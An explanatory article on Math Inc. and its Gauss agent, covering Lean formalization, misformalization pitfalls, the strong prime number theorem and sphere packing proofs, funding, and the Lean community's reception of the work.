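# Math Inc. and its Gauss autoformalization agent

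## Math Inc., its founders and what formalizing a proof involves

Math Inc. is a company in Palo Alto, California, that builds AI systems for translating mathematics written for people into proofs that a computer can check. Christian Szegedy, a former Google researcher, and Jesse Han, a mathematician who had worked at OpenAI, launched it with several colleagues in 2025. Its main product, Gauss, is an AI agent, which is a language model that works through a long task on its own by writing files, running tools and revising its work when the tools report errors. In September 2025 Gauss completed a computer-checked proof of the strong prime number theorem, which estimates how many primes lie below a given number. In February 2026 it completed computer-checked proofs of which sphere packings are densest in 8 and in 24 dimensions.

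Mathematicians had already proved all of these theorems, and Gauss supplied formal proofs of them. The mathematician Thomas Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, defines a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, in practice by a computer, down to the foundations of mathematics and the rules of logic. A mathematician writing for a journal leaves out details that expert readers can fill in. Formalization means restoring those details and writing the proof in a language a machine can read. The work is slow. Hales proved Kepler's conjecture on sphere packing in three dimensions in 1998, and the formal verification took more than a decade after that. Autoformalization means giving this work to an AI system.

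### One small theorem

Gauss writes in Lean, a programming language that is also a proof assistant, meaning software in which people can write mathematics precisely enough for a machine to check it. Other such languages exist, but Lean is the most popular among mathematicians, according to Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*. Here is a complete Lean theorem:

```lean
theorem double_is_even (n : ℕ) : Even (n + n) := ⟨n, rfl⟩
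```

It states that any natural number added to itself is even, written `Even (n + n)`. Everything after `:=` is the proof. Lean's library defines a number as even when it equals r + r for some r, so a proof has to supply an r and a reason why the equation holds. This one supplies n and `rfl`, short for reflexivity, which proves that n + n equals n + n.

Lean treats a statement as a type, in the programmer's sense, and a proof as an object of that type. Checking a proof then means checking the types in a program, which is done by a small core program called the kernel. If the author had offered n + 1 in place of n, Lean would have rejected the line. This suits AI very well, because a language model may guess wildly and cite lemmas that do not exist, but its proof counts only if the kernel accepts it. The kernel is itself software and can have faults. In August 2026, Lean's creator, Leonardo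 de Moura, published a postmortem of one such fault, a "soundness bug", which is a kind that can let the kernel accept a false statement. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post on how to read claims of Lean verification, presents the bug as a reason for care but still describes Lean code as an important signal.

A Lean file can also compile with a proof missing. If an author types the keyword `sorry` where the proof should go, Lean gives a warning but lets other theorems use the statement as if it had been proved. A "sorry-free" development contains no `sorry`, but it can still rely on unproved statements, because an author can declare them as axioms instead. This can be legitimate. *Beyond the Library* (2026), which presents an autoformalization system called Theo, deliberately takes a paper's borrowed results as axioms so that the effort goes into what the paper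 itself contributes, much as a referee's would.

The word `Even` in the example comes from Mathlib, the shared library of mathematics in Lean, whose human reviewers vet each addition. More than 600 contributors had expanded it to about 2 million lines by March 2026, according to Math Inc.'s *Completing the formal proof of higher-dimensional sphere packing* (2026). A project has to build whatever Mathlib lacks before it can state its theorem, so the mathematicians who began formalizing sphere packing in 2024 had to write their own definitions and theorems about lattices and modular forms.

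Large projects therefore often work from a blueprint, a detailed plan in ordinary mathematical prose that splits the proof into small statements and records how they depend on each other. Someone writes the formal statements with `sorry` in place of the proofs. Anyone can then pick a statement and prove it while knowing little about the rest, so human volunteers or AI agents can divide the proof among themselves. *Numina Fuse* (Asher, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes an application in which agents run for hours while the user supervises them through views of the blueprint, the dependency graph and the Lean code.

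### Translating a statement and translating a proof

Formalizing a theorem involves two translations, and they go wrong in different ways. If the proof is wrong, Lean rejects it. If the statement is wrong, very possibly nothing happens at all. Consider an attempt at Goldbach's conjecture of 1742, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes:

```lean
theorem goldbach (n : ℕ) (h : Even n) (h2 : 2 < n) :
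    ∃ p q : ℕ, p.Prime → q.Prime → n = p + q :=
  ⟨0, 0, fun hp => absurd hp Nat.not_prime_zero⟩
```

The author has written an arrow, "if … then", where "and" belonged. The theorem now says only that there are two numbers p and q that add up to n *if* both are prime. Zero is not prime, so taking zero for both satisfies it. The proof contains no `sorry` and no extra axiom, and Lean is right to accept it because the statement is true, but the statement isn't Goldbach's conjecture. A formal statement that Lean accepts but that does not express what its author meant is called a misformalization.

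Anyone who wants to rely on a Lean theorem therefore has to read its statement and the definitions beneath it, but not the proof. If someone had defined `Even` carelessly, every theorem about even numbers would inherit the mistake. In *Palomar*, which announces a registry for Lean-verified mathematics, Tao (2026) asks for much the same: the proofs must typecheck, they must not introduce hidden axioms, and the formal statements must match the informal claims in meaning. Software can determine whether a proof typechecks and which axioms it uses, but judging whether the meanings match requires understanding both versions.

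Such judges are now short of time. Asher and colleagues observe that agents write Lean faster than people can read it. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers at once, around 45 percent of them with some Lean code, and by mid-November nobody had systematically run the tests that Xena recommends for AI-written code. According to the Chinese technology outlet 新智元's *数学要“毕业”了，xAI联创宣判* (2026), an AI told Stephen Wolfram, the creator of Mathematica, that a proof had passed, but it had actually proved something other than what he wanted.

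Translating the proof takes far more work but carries less of this danger. An autoformalizer has to prove theorems as well as translate them, because written proofs routinely omit intermediate steps. It must reconstruct those steps or discover that they do not work. Theo, the system in *Beyond the Library*, exposed a gap of this sort in a published paper from STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science.

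### Szegedy's research agenda

Szegedy built a research agenda on that overlap. According to TWIML AI's *Christian Szegedy*, he attended a special mathematics class in Hungary, earned his doctorate in Bonn, and worked on mathematical methods for chip design before spending more than ten years at Google. He became known there mostly for computer vision. He created Inception, the image-recognition network that won the 2014 ImageNet contest, and co-invented batch normalization, which made deep networks easier to train by rescaling the signals inside them. He was also first author of the paper that drew attention to adversarial examples, images with changes too small for a person to notice that cause a network to misread them. In 2016 he turned to proofs with DeepMath, a project that used neural networks to choose which known facts an automated prover should try.

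His 2020 paper *A Promising Path Towards Autoformalization and General Artificial Intelligence* set out the larger plan. People have written an enormous amount of informal mathematics and very little formal mathematics, so there is not much for a prover to learn from. Szegedy proposed to let translation and proving train each other:

1. A translator, weak at first, reads ordinary mathematical text and proposes formal versions of its statements.
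2. A prover tries to prove them, and the proof checker throws out every failed attempt.
3. The system compares the surviving statements with the original text and keeps those that appear to mean the same.
4. Translator and prover both train on the enlarged collection, and the round starts again with better versions of each.

Comparing meaning is the weak point. The kernel checks the proofs, but a model has to judge whether a formal statement matches its source, and the kernel can't check that judgment. Whether a statement can be proved is a poor test of whether it matches. The misstated Goldbach theorem above is far easier to prove than the real one, so a loop that favoured statements it could prove would tend to collect misformalizations.

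Two years later, language models were good enough to try part of the plan. In *Autoformalization with Large Language Models* (2022), Yuhuai Wu, Albert Jiang, Szegedy and colleagues had general-purpose models translate competition problems into Isabelle, another proof assistant. The models translated 25.3 percent of the statements perfectly. The researchers then trained a prover on machine-translated statements, and its success rate on miniF2F, a benchmark of olympiad-style problems, rose from 29.6 to 35.2 percent. This was encouraging for the loop because the prover improved even though most translations contained errors. The figures are now out of date as a measure of what models can do. According to 新智元, an internal Anthropic model finished a complete Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in September 2026 after 11 days of work.

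### From Morph Labs to Math Inc.

Szegedy became one of the twelve founding members of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, in 2023. He left in February 2025 to work on formal mathematics and joined Morph Labs, which Jesse Han had founded. TWIML AI's podcast episode *Autoformalization and Verifiable Superintelligence with Christian Szegedy* (2 September 2025) still introduced him as Morph's chief scientist nine days before Math Inc. announced Gauss.

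Han came to the subject from mathematics, earning his doctorate under Hales at the University of Pittsburgh. With Floris van Doorn, he wrote a Lean proof that the usual axioms of mathematics can neither prove nor disprove the continuum hypothesis, which concerns the sizes of infinite sets. At OpenAI he worked on provers that pair a language model with a proof assistant. He co-developed a method there that extracts additional training data from inside existing formal proofs, and it raised a Lean prover's success rate from about 32 to 48 percent, according to AI Engineer's *Jesse Han*, a conference biography. He also co-created miniF2F, the benchmark used in the 2022 experiment.

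Morph Labs worked on both theorem proving and infrastructure. In 2023 Han released Morph Prover, an open conversational assistant for Lean, and acknowledged that it made up lemmas and mixed up versions of Lean. Morph later built a cloud service that can snapshot a running computer environment and copy it many times. This helps with proof search because an agent stuck at a difficult step can try several continuations from the same point and keep whichever one Lean accepts.

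The link between the two companies is clearest in a result from June 2025. Morph Labs announced a Lean formalization, about 3,500 lines long, of a theorem by the Dutch mathematician Nicolaas de Bruijn that bears on the abc conjecture. The conjecture concerns whole numbers with no common factor that satisfy a + b = c. The product of the different primes that divide a, b or c is usually larger than c. One exception is 1 + 8 = 9, where the primes are 2 and 3 and their product is 6. The conjecture is that, for any exponent greater than 1, only finitely many triples have a c larger than the product raised to that exponent. De Bruijn's theorem yields only the weaker conclusion that the conjecture holds almost always, meaning that violations are rare among all triples.

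Math Inc. lists the de Bruijn formalization as the first entry in its own record, followed by formalizations of the prime number theorem (25,000 lines) and sphere packing (about 200,000 lines). *Autoformalization is Required for Sovereignty*, Electric Sheep's essay on why the firm Robot invested in Math Inc., goes further and credits the de Bruijn proof to Gauss. It also calls the formalization "Trinity", a name Math Inc. uses for computing infrastructure. It is safer to say that Han and Szegedy brought one line of work from Morph Labs to Math Inc., and that the agent called Gauss became public in September 2025.

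Jared Duker Lichtman, another member of the team, is a number theorist at Stanford who proved Erdős's primitive set conjecture, about sets of whole numbers in which no member divides another. In *Gauss*, a talk at MIT's number theory seminar, Lichtman and Han (2025) said they hoped the agent would help working mathematicians, especially those who write no formal code themselves. Auguste Poiroux, a researcher on the team, shared the announcement with people who write formal code. On 11 September 2025, he opened a thread on the Lean community's forum, *Math, Inc, and Gauss discussion* (Poiroux, 2025), and asked what would make the tool useful to them.

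"We were a very small team," Poiroux told Scientific American about the autumn of 2025. Math Inc. could not both improve Gauss and keep working on sphere packing at the time, so it chose to improve Gauss. Electric Sheep later named Alex Gu, Cameron Freer and Dean Cureton alongside Han, Lichtman and Poiroux, but did not give a headcount.

Szegedy is missing from that list, and his present position is unclear. By 9 May 2026, AletheAI's *Leadership* page listed him as the company's co-founder and chief executive, with the theoretical physicist Michael R. Douglas as co-founder and chief scientist. AletheAI says its projects include libraries of machine-verified mathematics and tools for checking scientific software, so its work is close to Math Inc.'s. But the undated notes to a podcast interview, Audible's *Inside xAI, and the Bet on AI Math*, were online that same month and describe Szegedy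 as "now at Math Inc". Neither page mentions a departure. He may have left Math Inc. before May 2026 or held both positions for a while. Either way, Han is Math Inc.'s chief executive.

### Money, customers and access

The funding database VCBacked's *Math* (2026) lists a single round for Math Inc., a $15 million seed investment in March 2026, and names Torch Capital, Robot Ventures and Chapter One as investors. The list is probably incomplete. Hack VC, a venture firm that specializes in cryptocurrency, has also announced an investment, without giving an amount, and Robot described its own as "doubling down", which suggests that it had invested before. The sum is small for this field. Axiom, another company working on AI and formal mathematics, raised $200 million in March 2026, and Harmonic had raised $120 million in a round the year before, by the figures in Asher (2026), in *Formalize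 everything, now!*

Investors are backing Math Inc. more for its potential to verify software than to prove theorems. In *Why We Invested in Math Inc*, written for Hack VC, Dahme argues that once machines write most of the world's code, assurance that the code is correct will be scarcer than the code itself. The technical basis for this is reasonably solid, because a program's requirements can be stated formally, like a theorem, and the same kernel can check a proof that the program meets them. But a program can provably meet the wrong specification, which is the same problem as with the Goldbach theorem above, and Electric Sheep concedes that specification is "the real bottleneck".

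It is unclear whether anyone will pay for Math Inc.'s work. Dahme compares the company to Cadence, which makes software for verifying chip designs before manufacture. He acknowledges that faulty software can usually be patched, unlike a faulty chip, and that no general rule requires anyone to verify AI-written code formally. He calls the expectation that this will change "the central bet". For now, the customers he points to are in or near government. He mentions early work involving Galois and RAND, and a fast-track contract with DARPA, the US military's research agency. Neither investor names a commercial customer, though Robot cites a formalization of FRI, a protocol that some cryptographic systems use to check long computations with little computing.

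These essays should be read with some caution. Han and Lichtman co-wrote Robot's essay. Dahme credits Han with developing GPT-f, an early neural theorem prover, but Stanislas Polu and Ilya Sutskever wrote the original GPT-f paper, and Han's contribution was to later work in Lean.

DARPA's support is better documented, since Math Inc. thanks the agency's expMath (Exponentiating Mathematics) program in its sphere packing announcement. In February 2026 slides hosted by the Topos Institute (2026), the program's head listed Math Inc. beside Harmonic, Axiom and Logical Intelligence under the words "amazing progress", but also noted that people had still checked and corrected the translations and elaborated proofs by hand. Math Inc. likewise writes that Gauss produced most of the statements and proofs in its prime number theorem project, with "targeted human scaffolding and review of key lemmas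 and strategies".

In March 2026 Math Inc. was inviting people to register for early access to Gauss. It also released OpenGauss, an open-source harness, which is the software around a language model that gives it tools and keeps track of its work. *AIProver* (2026), a paper on another autoformalization system, cites OpenGauss as a 2026 publication. According to Math Inc.'s *Open Gauss* documentation, the program has separate workflows for drafting, proving and formalizing, lets several agents share a Lean project, and sets up the Lean tools they need. Han has also worked on FormalQualBench, which, according to AI Engineer, tests whether a formal proof establishes its intended claim without unauthorized axioms or loopholes in the specification.

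## How Gauss formalized the strong prime number theorem

The prime number theorem gives x/log x as the approximate number of primes up to x, where log is the natural logarithm. The ratio of the true count to this estimate tends to 1 as x grows. For x = 1,000,000, the estimate is about 72,382, but there are 78,498 primes, so it is almost 8 percent too low. Roughly one in every log t numbers near a large number t is prime, so primes become less common as t grows. Adding up the density 1/log t up to x is therefore more accurate than applying the density at x to the whole range. This total is called the logarithmic integral, and at x = 1,000,000 it is about 78,628, only 130 too high.

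Both estimates satisfy the basic theorem, which concerns only the ratio. The strong form also bounds the error. Number theorists usually state it for the Chebyshev function ψ(x), which adds log p for every power of a prime p up to x. For example, ψ(10) adds log 2 three times (for 2, 4 and 8), log 3 twice, and log 5 and log 7 once each, which comes to about 7.83. The basic theorem is equivalent to ψ(x)/x tending to 1. The strong theorem is

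|ψ(x) − x| ≤ C · x · exp(−c · √(log x))

for some positive constants C and c and all sufficiently large x. A bound of the same shape holds for the gap between the number of primes and the logarithmic integral. It fails for x/log x, whose error is roughly x/(log x)² and eventually becomes far larger.

The strong prime number theorem doesn't guarantee any particular accuracy at x = 1 million. *Prime Number Theorem with Remainder Term* (Song and Yao, 2024) proves a version in the proof assistant Isabelle with c = 1/3653. With that value, the exponential factor in the error bound doesn't fall to one half until x has about 2.8 million digits.

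### What PNT+ had already proved

Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University and Terence Tao started PrimeNumberTheoremAnd, or PNT+, on 31 January 2024. People had already proved the basic theorem in other proof assistants at least four times, but Mathlib did not contain it. The organizers wanted it as a step towards the Chebotarev density theorem, a much more general result that the formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem will need. In *Workshop on PNT+*, Kontorovich lists three original approaches. The "weak" one would give the basic theorem, the "medium" one an error bound with (log x)^(1/10) in the exponent, and the "strong" one the bound above, with (log x)^(1/2).

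The difference between those exponents has a large effect on the bounds. If c were 1 and x were 10^100, the medium bound would be about 5.6 times smaller than x, and the strong bound would be about 3.9 million times smaller than x.

The exponents come from the Riemann zeta function, ζ. One can write ψ(x) as an integral involving ζ′/ζ, the "logarithmic derivative" of zeta, along a vertical line in the complex plane. Moving the line to the left past the point 1 produces the main term, x. The remainder shrinks as the line moves further left, but ζ′/ζ blows up wherever zeta is zero, so the line has to stay in a region that provably contains no zeros. In outline, the calculation then goes as follows:

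1. Up to height T, the medium proof uses a strip of width A/(log T)⁹, where A is a constant. Moving the line across it leaves an error of about x · exp(−A · log x/(log T)⁹).
2. Cutting the integral off at height T adds an error of roughly x/T.
3. The best T makes the two errors about equal. That happens when log T is about (log x)^(1/10), which is where the medium exponent comes from.
4. With a wider strip, of width A/log T, the same calculation gives (log x)^(1/2).

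PNT+ proved the basic theorem on 8 April 2024, less than ten weeks after the project began. The medium theorem took until summer 2025. The index of the project's forum channel, Zulip Chat Archive's *PrimeNumberTheorem+*, lists a thread called "MediumPNT is Done!" with a last message dated 29 July 2025. The remaining work was mostly the wider zero-free region and the complex analysis behind it.

Lichtman and Han described Gauss's proof as completing the January 2024 challenge. That is fair for Lean, but Song and Yao had formalized the strong form of the theorem in Isabelle more than a year earlier.

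### How people and Gauss divided the work

Kontorovich (2025), in *The Shape of Math To Come*, splits formalization into four jobs. A decomposer breaks the mathematics into small steps, a translator writes them in Lean, a solver proves them, and a conductor decides what to do when something fails. He writes that in the Gauss project, Jared Lichtman was the decomposer and Gauss did the translating and solving autonomously. In Poiroux's account on the Lean forum, people played a larger part and also did much of the conducting.

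People wrote the blueprint first, although a language model supplied some of its informal proofs. Gauss then took the blueprint's statements one at a time, mainly starting from the "leaves", the simple statements that don't depend on any others. It wrote each statement in Lean and tried to prove it. If it failed, it finished with an analysis of why. Sometimes the Lean statement was wrong, sometimes the step was too big, and sometimes the blueprint itself contained an incorrect statement.

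People then edited the blueprint in ordinary mathematical language and Gauss tried again. Poiroux gave the example of a lemma called `I_is_antiderivative`. Judging by its name, it establishes that one function is an antiderivative of another, which a textbook might prove in a line or two. Gauss could not prove it in one piece, so a mathematician had to add intermediate statements until the lemma had its own dependency graph. Poiroux called the mathematician's role "critical". The team also checked the most important Lean statements by hand and reworded the source where a statement did not match it.

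Gauss could manage larger steps as it approached the final theorem. Poiroux said that its performance improved over the course of the project, but he did not say whether this was because the team had improved the agent or because Gauss had more proved lemmas to build on.

*The strong Prime Number Theorem*, Math Inc.'s description accompanying the code, credits Gauss with four files, on complex analysis, the logarithmic derivative, the zeta function and the zero-free region. These contain the part that PNT+ lacked. The team adapted three other files from PNT+, including the one that derives the final theorem. According to Poiroux, they modified a few statements there, in particular changing the exponent, and used Gauss to repair the proofs that broke as a result. The calculation above suggests that this was possible because the final argument has much the same shape once a wider strip is available.

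The finished development has more than 25,000 lines and about 1,100 theorems and definitions. Math Inc. gives the time to completion as three weeks.

Poiroux said that Math Inc. had not trained Gauss on PNT+. A forum member, Matteo Cipollina, asked whether the team had instead shown PNT+'s definitions and lemmas to the agent as it worked, and got no answer. At least for the adapted files, Gauss must have had access to the human-written code.

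### A true lemma with the wrong meaning

Working upward from the leaves carries a risk, which Jason Rute raised in Poiroux's thread. Suppose the blueprint needs the fact that 1/2 is less than 1, and the agent writes:

```lean
theorem half_less_than_one : 1/2 < 1 := by norm_num
```

Lean treats plain numerals as natural numbers unless something in the statement indicates otherwise. Division of natural numbers discards the remainder, so 1/2 is 0 and the theorem 1/2 < 1 becomes 0 < 1. Lean correctly accepts it, but the theorem is useless several lemmas later, when a proof needs the fact about the real number 1/2. Rute wanted to know whether Gauss kept the first version of a statement that it could prove or kept several until one turned out to be useful.

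Poiroux replied that this had happened a few times. In later steps the agent sometimes skipped the bad lemma and sometimes used it. More often a misformalized statement could not be proved, and a person had to step in. He did not describe any search over alternative versions.

A lemma of this kind can waste a lot of time, but it can't make the final theorem false, because Lean accepts the proof only if the theorem follows from the lemmas as stated. Lean can't check whether the final statement and the definitions it uses express the intended mathematics. This risk is smaller for the strong prime number theorem because it can be stated with a few standard functions. Rute counted only about 30 definitions in the whole development, all of them basic.

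Four months later the same mistake occurred in PNT+. *A small cautionary tale with autoformalization* (Tao, 2026) reports that GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, had translated an inequality using whole-number division, so that n^(3/2) became n^1. Google DeepMind's prover AlphaProof proved the wrong inequality very quickly. Tao blamed himself for not reviewing the translation carefully enough. He observed that a person would probably have noticed that the lemma was suspiciously easy, but the AI tools might not.

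AlphaProof offers a partial remedy because it searches for a proof of a statement and of its negation at the same time. When Kontorovich tried it on PNT+, it disproved "embarrassingly many" of the statements he had written, and he could usually see which assumption he had left out. But this method catches only false statements, so it would miss Rute's example, which is true.

Szegedy is far less worried. When Kontorovich raised these difficulties with him, he answered, "Don't you *believe* in mathematics?" He argued that people discover and correct a wrong statement when they try to use it, and that a wrong statement nobody uses does no harm. Kontorovich gives a supporting example. Lean defines 1/0 as 0, so the claim that for every positive ε there is a natural number N with 1/N < ε has a silly proof that takes N = 0. Anyone who tries to use the claim to show that 1/n tends to 0 will get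 stuck and find the mistake. Kontorovich still does not accept the general argument, and holds himself responsible for any formal statement, whoever or whatever translated it.

Szegedy's argument works best for lemmas in the middle of a proof, because later steps depend on them, and is weakest for the final theorem, since there may be nothing that depends on it yet. Tao likewise says that errors like his correct themselves as long as people have formalized the final theorems correctly.

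### How the Lean community received it

Most people in Poiroux's thread were impressed and then read the code. Adam Topaz thought it "pretty generous" to call the blueprint high-level, since most of its lemmas would be implicit steps in an ordinary proof. Poiroux agreed that it was dense and explained that the team used it to guide Gauss. Rute doubted that this approach would scale to Fermat's Last Theorem, joking that Lichtman would have to learn the proof first. A year later, an internal Anthropic model finished a Lean proof of the theorem.

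Filippo Nuccio searched the code for the Lean keywords `structure` and `class`, which programmers use to bundle related objects and properties into reusable concepts, and found neither. He would have expected a human team to invent some such concepts in a project of this size. Alfredo Moreira-Rosa attributed their absence to the instructions, because in his experience language models write flat code unless someone asks for abstractions. David Renshaw ran a tool that looks for shorter proofs, and its top findings were a duplicated lemma and two lemmas that followed trivially from existing results.

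Kim Morrison found that the complex analysis file produced an error, and asked how well Gauss could update the project to newer versions of Lean and Mathlib. Morrison considered such repairs essential if an autoformalizer is to take part in the wider ecosystem. Math Inc. did not respond in the thread.

Math Inc. also did not answer questions about cost, computing time or what rewards, if any, it had used to train Gauss. Rute could not tell whether Math Inc. had trained a model at all or had built an agent around existing ones. Another member guessed that Gauss used a tree search, because the announcement mentioned Morph's service for copying running computer environments. This guess is plausible but unconfirmed. Anthony Wang, who attended the talk at MIT, found it "very light on technical details".

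### Three weeks against 18 months

Math Inc. compared its three weeks with the roughly 18 months that PNT+ had taken. It also wrote that agents with expert guidance can condense "many months or years" of formalization into a few weeks. Gauss was fast, but the comparison with PNT+ exaggerates its advantage.

PNT+ spent part of its 18 months teaching people. Kontorovich describes the project in his slides as "not exactly" research and "not exactly" teaching, and Rute noted that the participants were not Lean experts. The project also seems not to have been in a hurry. When Irving (2025) offered help in *Things to work on* in July 2025, Kontorovich replied that he was keeping the last part of the medium theorem off the main thread so that workshop newcomers could finish it before the experts did.

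The two efforts also had different starting points and goals. PNT+ spent its 18 months on the basic and medium theorems, and Gauss then started from the results. Maksym Radziwill, who had worked on the medium theorem, found big chunks of it, with minor changes, in Math Inc.'s final file. PNT+ also meant to contribute its code to Mathlib. The day before the project officially started, Ian Jauslin confirmed this in *Upstreaming to Mathlib*, a thread opened by Nash (2024). Gauss's three weeks did not include contributing code to Mathlib.

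Song and Yao's formalization is a better comparison. According to Kontorovich's slides, their paper reports that the strong theorem took one month in Isabelle, where they could build on a much bigger library of complex analysis. Gauss had to produce more of that material itself, but it had Lichtman's detailed blueprint. Nobody can work out how much labour Gauss saved without knowing how many hours people spent on that blueprint and how much the computing cost.

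Kontorovich told the forum on 12 September 2025 that Gauss's proof was "a great achievement" with "many caveats", and promised fuller comments within days, but none followed in that thread. The closest to those comments is *The Shape of Math To Come*, written the same month, which calls the proof a significant milestone. It also argues that a growing library needs polished, maintainable code, and that AI must learn to write it.

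### What became of the code

The day after the announcement, Kontorovich (2025), in *Merging with Morph*, asked for a volunteer to bring the new proof into PNT+. He thought the project lacked only the Borel–Carathéodory theorem, which bounds the size of a complex function using a bound on its real part, and that about 1,000 of Gauss's 22,000 lines would be enough. Jesse Han gave permission to take anything useful. Alastair Irving looked more closely and estimated that PNT+ would need about half of the code, and tidying so many small lemmas for Mathlib looked to him like "a fairly thankless task".

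Tao proposed writing a new blueprint for human formalizers, using Math Inc.'s as inspiration. He saw the episode as an accidental test of how to import one project into another written in a very different style. He wrote that the only stated goal of PNT+ was to prove versions of the theorem, but that the project also had unstated goals for how the proof should be structured, which its participants now had a chance to articulate.

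Radziwill asked why anyone should tidy a proof that Lean already accepts. Kevin Buzzard, who leads the Fermat project, answered that Lean doesn't try to be backward compatible, so fragile code keeps breaking and someone has to fix it each time. Math Inc. had switched off most of the linters, the automatic checks that Mathlib uses to catch such problems. Buzzard was "genuinely scared" that AI companies would prove useful theorems, publish a blog post and move on, leaving the community to maintain the code. Tao also had a mathematical reason for tidying the proof, since one that people had written or reorganized would be a better starting point for the Chebotarev theorem. He was happy to leave routine technical lemmas to AI.

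So people began redoing much of it. By 6 October 2025 Radziwill had written a new proof of Borel–Carathéodory, and a week later he had sharpened a related bound from the blueprint. Progress then slowed. In January, Rossi (2026) asked in *Math-Inc Pulls* whether PNT+ still needed its own version of one lemma, and Radziwill said he had written it but never submitted it. His Borel–Carathéodory proof had been waiting at Mathlib for almost three months, partly because it had to be updated for Mathlib's new module system. Irving also found that an informal proof in the strong theorem's blueprint took a complex logarithm without dealing with its multiple values. This does not affect Gauss's completed Lean proof, but it shows that a blueprint can still contain a gap after a formal proof exists.

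Proving the remaining lemmas soon became much easier. Tao had begun a follow-on project on estimates with explicit constants, which IPAM's *Integrated Explicit Analytic Number Theory network* describes as using the PNT+ repository. According to *When Terence Tao Says AI Crossed the Critical Threshold of Math Formalization* (2026), Tao wrote in June 2026 that AI was completing almost every formalization task he posted there within hours. Only weeks earlier, skilled volunteers had taken weeks to claim and finish such tasks. In August 2026 the project page of PrimeNumberTheoremAnd still listed the prime number theorem "with classical error term" as its objective, though the description may have been out of date.

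## Sphere packing, the dispute over finished work, and rival systems

Gauss's next large result completed a project that another team was still working on. The sphere packing problem is to find the largest fraction of space that equal, non-overlapping balls can fill. In eight dimensions, the best arrangement centers a ball on every point of the E8 lattice, a highly symmetric grid. The balls fill π⁴/384 of the space, or about 25 percent. Maryna Viazovska proved in 2016 that no arrangement does better, and won a Fields Medal in 2022.

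Her proof uses a bound that Henry Cohn and Noam Elkies published in 2003. It needs a smooth, rapidly shrinking function f that is never positive at a distance of 1 or more from the origin. The Fourier transform of f, written f̂, describes f as a mixture of waves, and it must never be negative. For balls centred on a lattice whose points are at least 1 apart, the argument is short:

1. Adding up f over the lattice gives the same total as adding up f̂ over a related "dual" lattice and dividing by V, the volume per lattice point. This is the Poisson summation formula.
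2. The sum of f is at most f(0), because f is zero or negative at every other lattice point.
3. The sum of f̂, divided by V, is at least f̂(0)/V, because no term is negative.
4. So 1/V is at most f(0)/f̂(0). Multiplying by the volume of a ball of radius 1/2 turns this into an upper limit on the density.

A further argument covers packings that are not lattices. Any suitable function f gives an upper limit on density, but it is usually too high. Viazovska found a "magic" function that gives a limit exactly equal to the density of the E8 packing. She built it from modular forms, which are highly symmetric functions of a complex variable.

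### The human project

Viazovska began formalizing this proof in March 2024 with Sidharth Hariharan, an undergraduate on exchange at EPFL, her university in Lausanne. According to the maintainers' history of the Sphere Packing Project, he was meant to learn the mathematics by writing it in Lean, taught by the person who had discovered it. Chris Birkbeck, Seewoo Lee, Gareth Ma and Bhavik Mehta joined them. They opened the code to the public in June 2025 and from October held weekly working sessions called "packathons".

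Much of their work was design. The magic function is a sum of integrals along paths in the complex plane, and Mathlib had few tools for such paths but could handle rectangles, so the team redrew the paths with right angles. Lee contributed a more algebraic proof of the final inequalities. The team also wrote the definitions and the statement of the theorem:

```lean
theorem SpherePacking.MainTheorem :
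    SpherePackingConstant 8 = E8Packing.density
```

The left side is the highest density that any packing in eight dimensions can approach. It relies on a definition of a packing as a set of centres and a positive distance, with every two centres at least that far apart.

### Five days, then two weeks

Two AI companies contacted the team in autumn 2025. Harmonic invited the contributors to use its prover, Aristotle, themselves. Math Inc. ran Gauss on the project's code and filled 30 `sorry`s, including a version of a contour integral that the team had been stuck on for months. It submitted some of these proofs and then stopped writing to the team for more than two months. On 30 January 2026 Jesse Han met Hariharan and his doctoral supervisor, Jeremy Avigad, in Pittsburgh. Han asked for help with dimension 24 and told them that Gauss had already finished dimension 8.

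*Progress in Formalizing Sphere Packing in Dimension 8* (Hariharan, Birkbeck and colleagues, 2026) reports that Gauss took five days to turn about 20,000 lines of Lean into a sorry-free development of 80,000, which a later pass cut to 60,000. The missing pieces included a proof that the Fourier transform leaves one part of the magic function unchanged and only flips the sign of the other. That proof requires deforming a path that touches the real line, where the modular forms are undefined, and Gauss found a way to do this.

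Scientific American's *What happens when AI starts checking mathematicians' work* describes Gauss as apparently able to translate and check a mathematical work "without human intervention". That is nearly right for the five days themselves. In *Discussion for Autoformalization* (Hariharan, 2026), a Lean forum thread, Auguste Poiroux said that people had asked Gauss to do some technical work, such as upgrading Lean, but had given it no mathematical hints and had not adjusted the blueprint, whereas they had adjusted it for the prime number theorem.

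It is much less accurate about what Gauss started with. Hariharan and colleagues, who include Poiroux, write that Gauss "directly used the human-written Lean code and blueprint". Birkbeck had another AI tool list the new definitions in Gauss's code. It found 161, mostly basic, and he concluded that people had written all the key definitions. According to Math Inc., the project team estimated that the rest of dimension 8 would have taken six more months with existing tools. That estimate is a better measure of the time Gauss saved than the two years since the project began.

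The 24-dimensional case is a better test of the agent's independence. Poiroux told Scientific American that Math Inc. gave Gauss only the published paper, and in two weeks it produced about 120,000 lines of Lean. It looked up other literature as needed. Gauss had no blueprint, but the proof uses techniques similar to those in the eight-dimensional proof, which had already been fully formalized in Lean. Gauss probably drew on the general definitions and results in that formalization.

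Math Inc.'s totals are roughly compatible with these figures. It writes that the work on dimension 24 expanded the whole development from 70,000 to about 200,000 lines. The starting figure falls between the 80,000 and 60,000 lines reported for dimension 8, so it may describe that code partway through the clean-up. Adding 120,000 lines gives 190,000, which is close to Math Inc.'s total. Math Inc. also mentions a peak of 500,000 lines before Gauss shortened its own work. If dimension 8 never exceeded 80,000 lines, the draft for dimension 24 must have passed 400,000. Gauss later removed most of that draft, so line counts are a poor guide to how much mathematics a formalization contains.

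Before anyone announced the result, Hariharan's team reviewed the dimension 8 code privately. They confirmed that Gauss had not altered their definitions and had used only Lean's standard axioms. They also looked for code that manipulated Lean itself, and David Renshaw ran the proof through a separate checking program. The team and Math Inc. announced both results together on 23 February 2026.

### When is a formalization finished?

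Three days after the announcement, a forum member found that the proof of the main theorem was still a `sorry` in the project's main branch. The maintainers had not merged Gauss's code. In September, Lee (2026) still called the project "ongoing" in *(auto)formalization, but why*.

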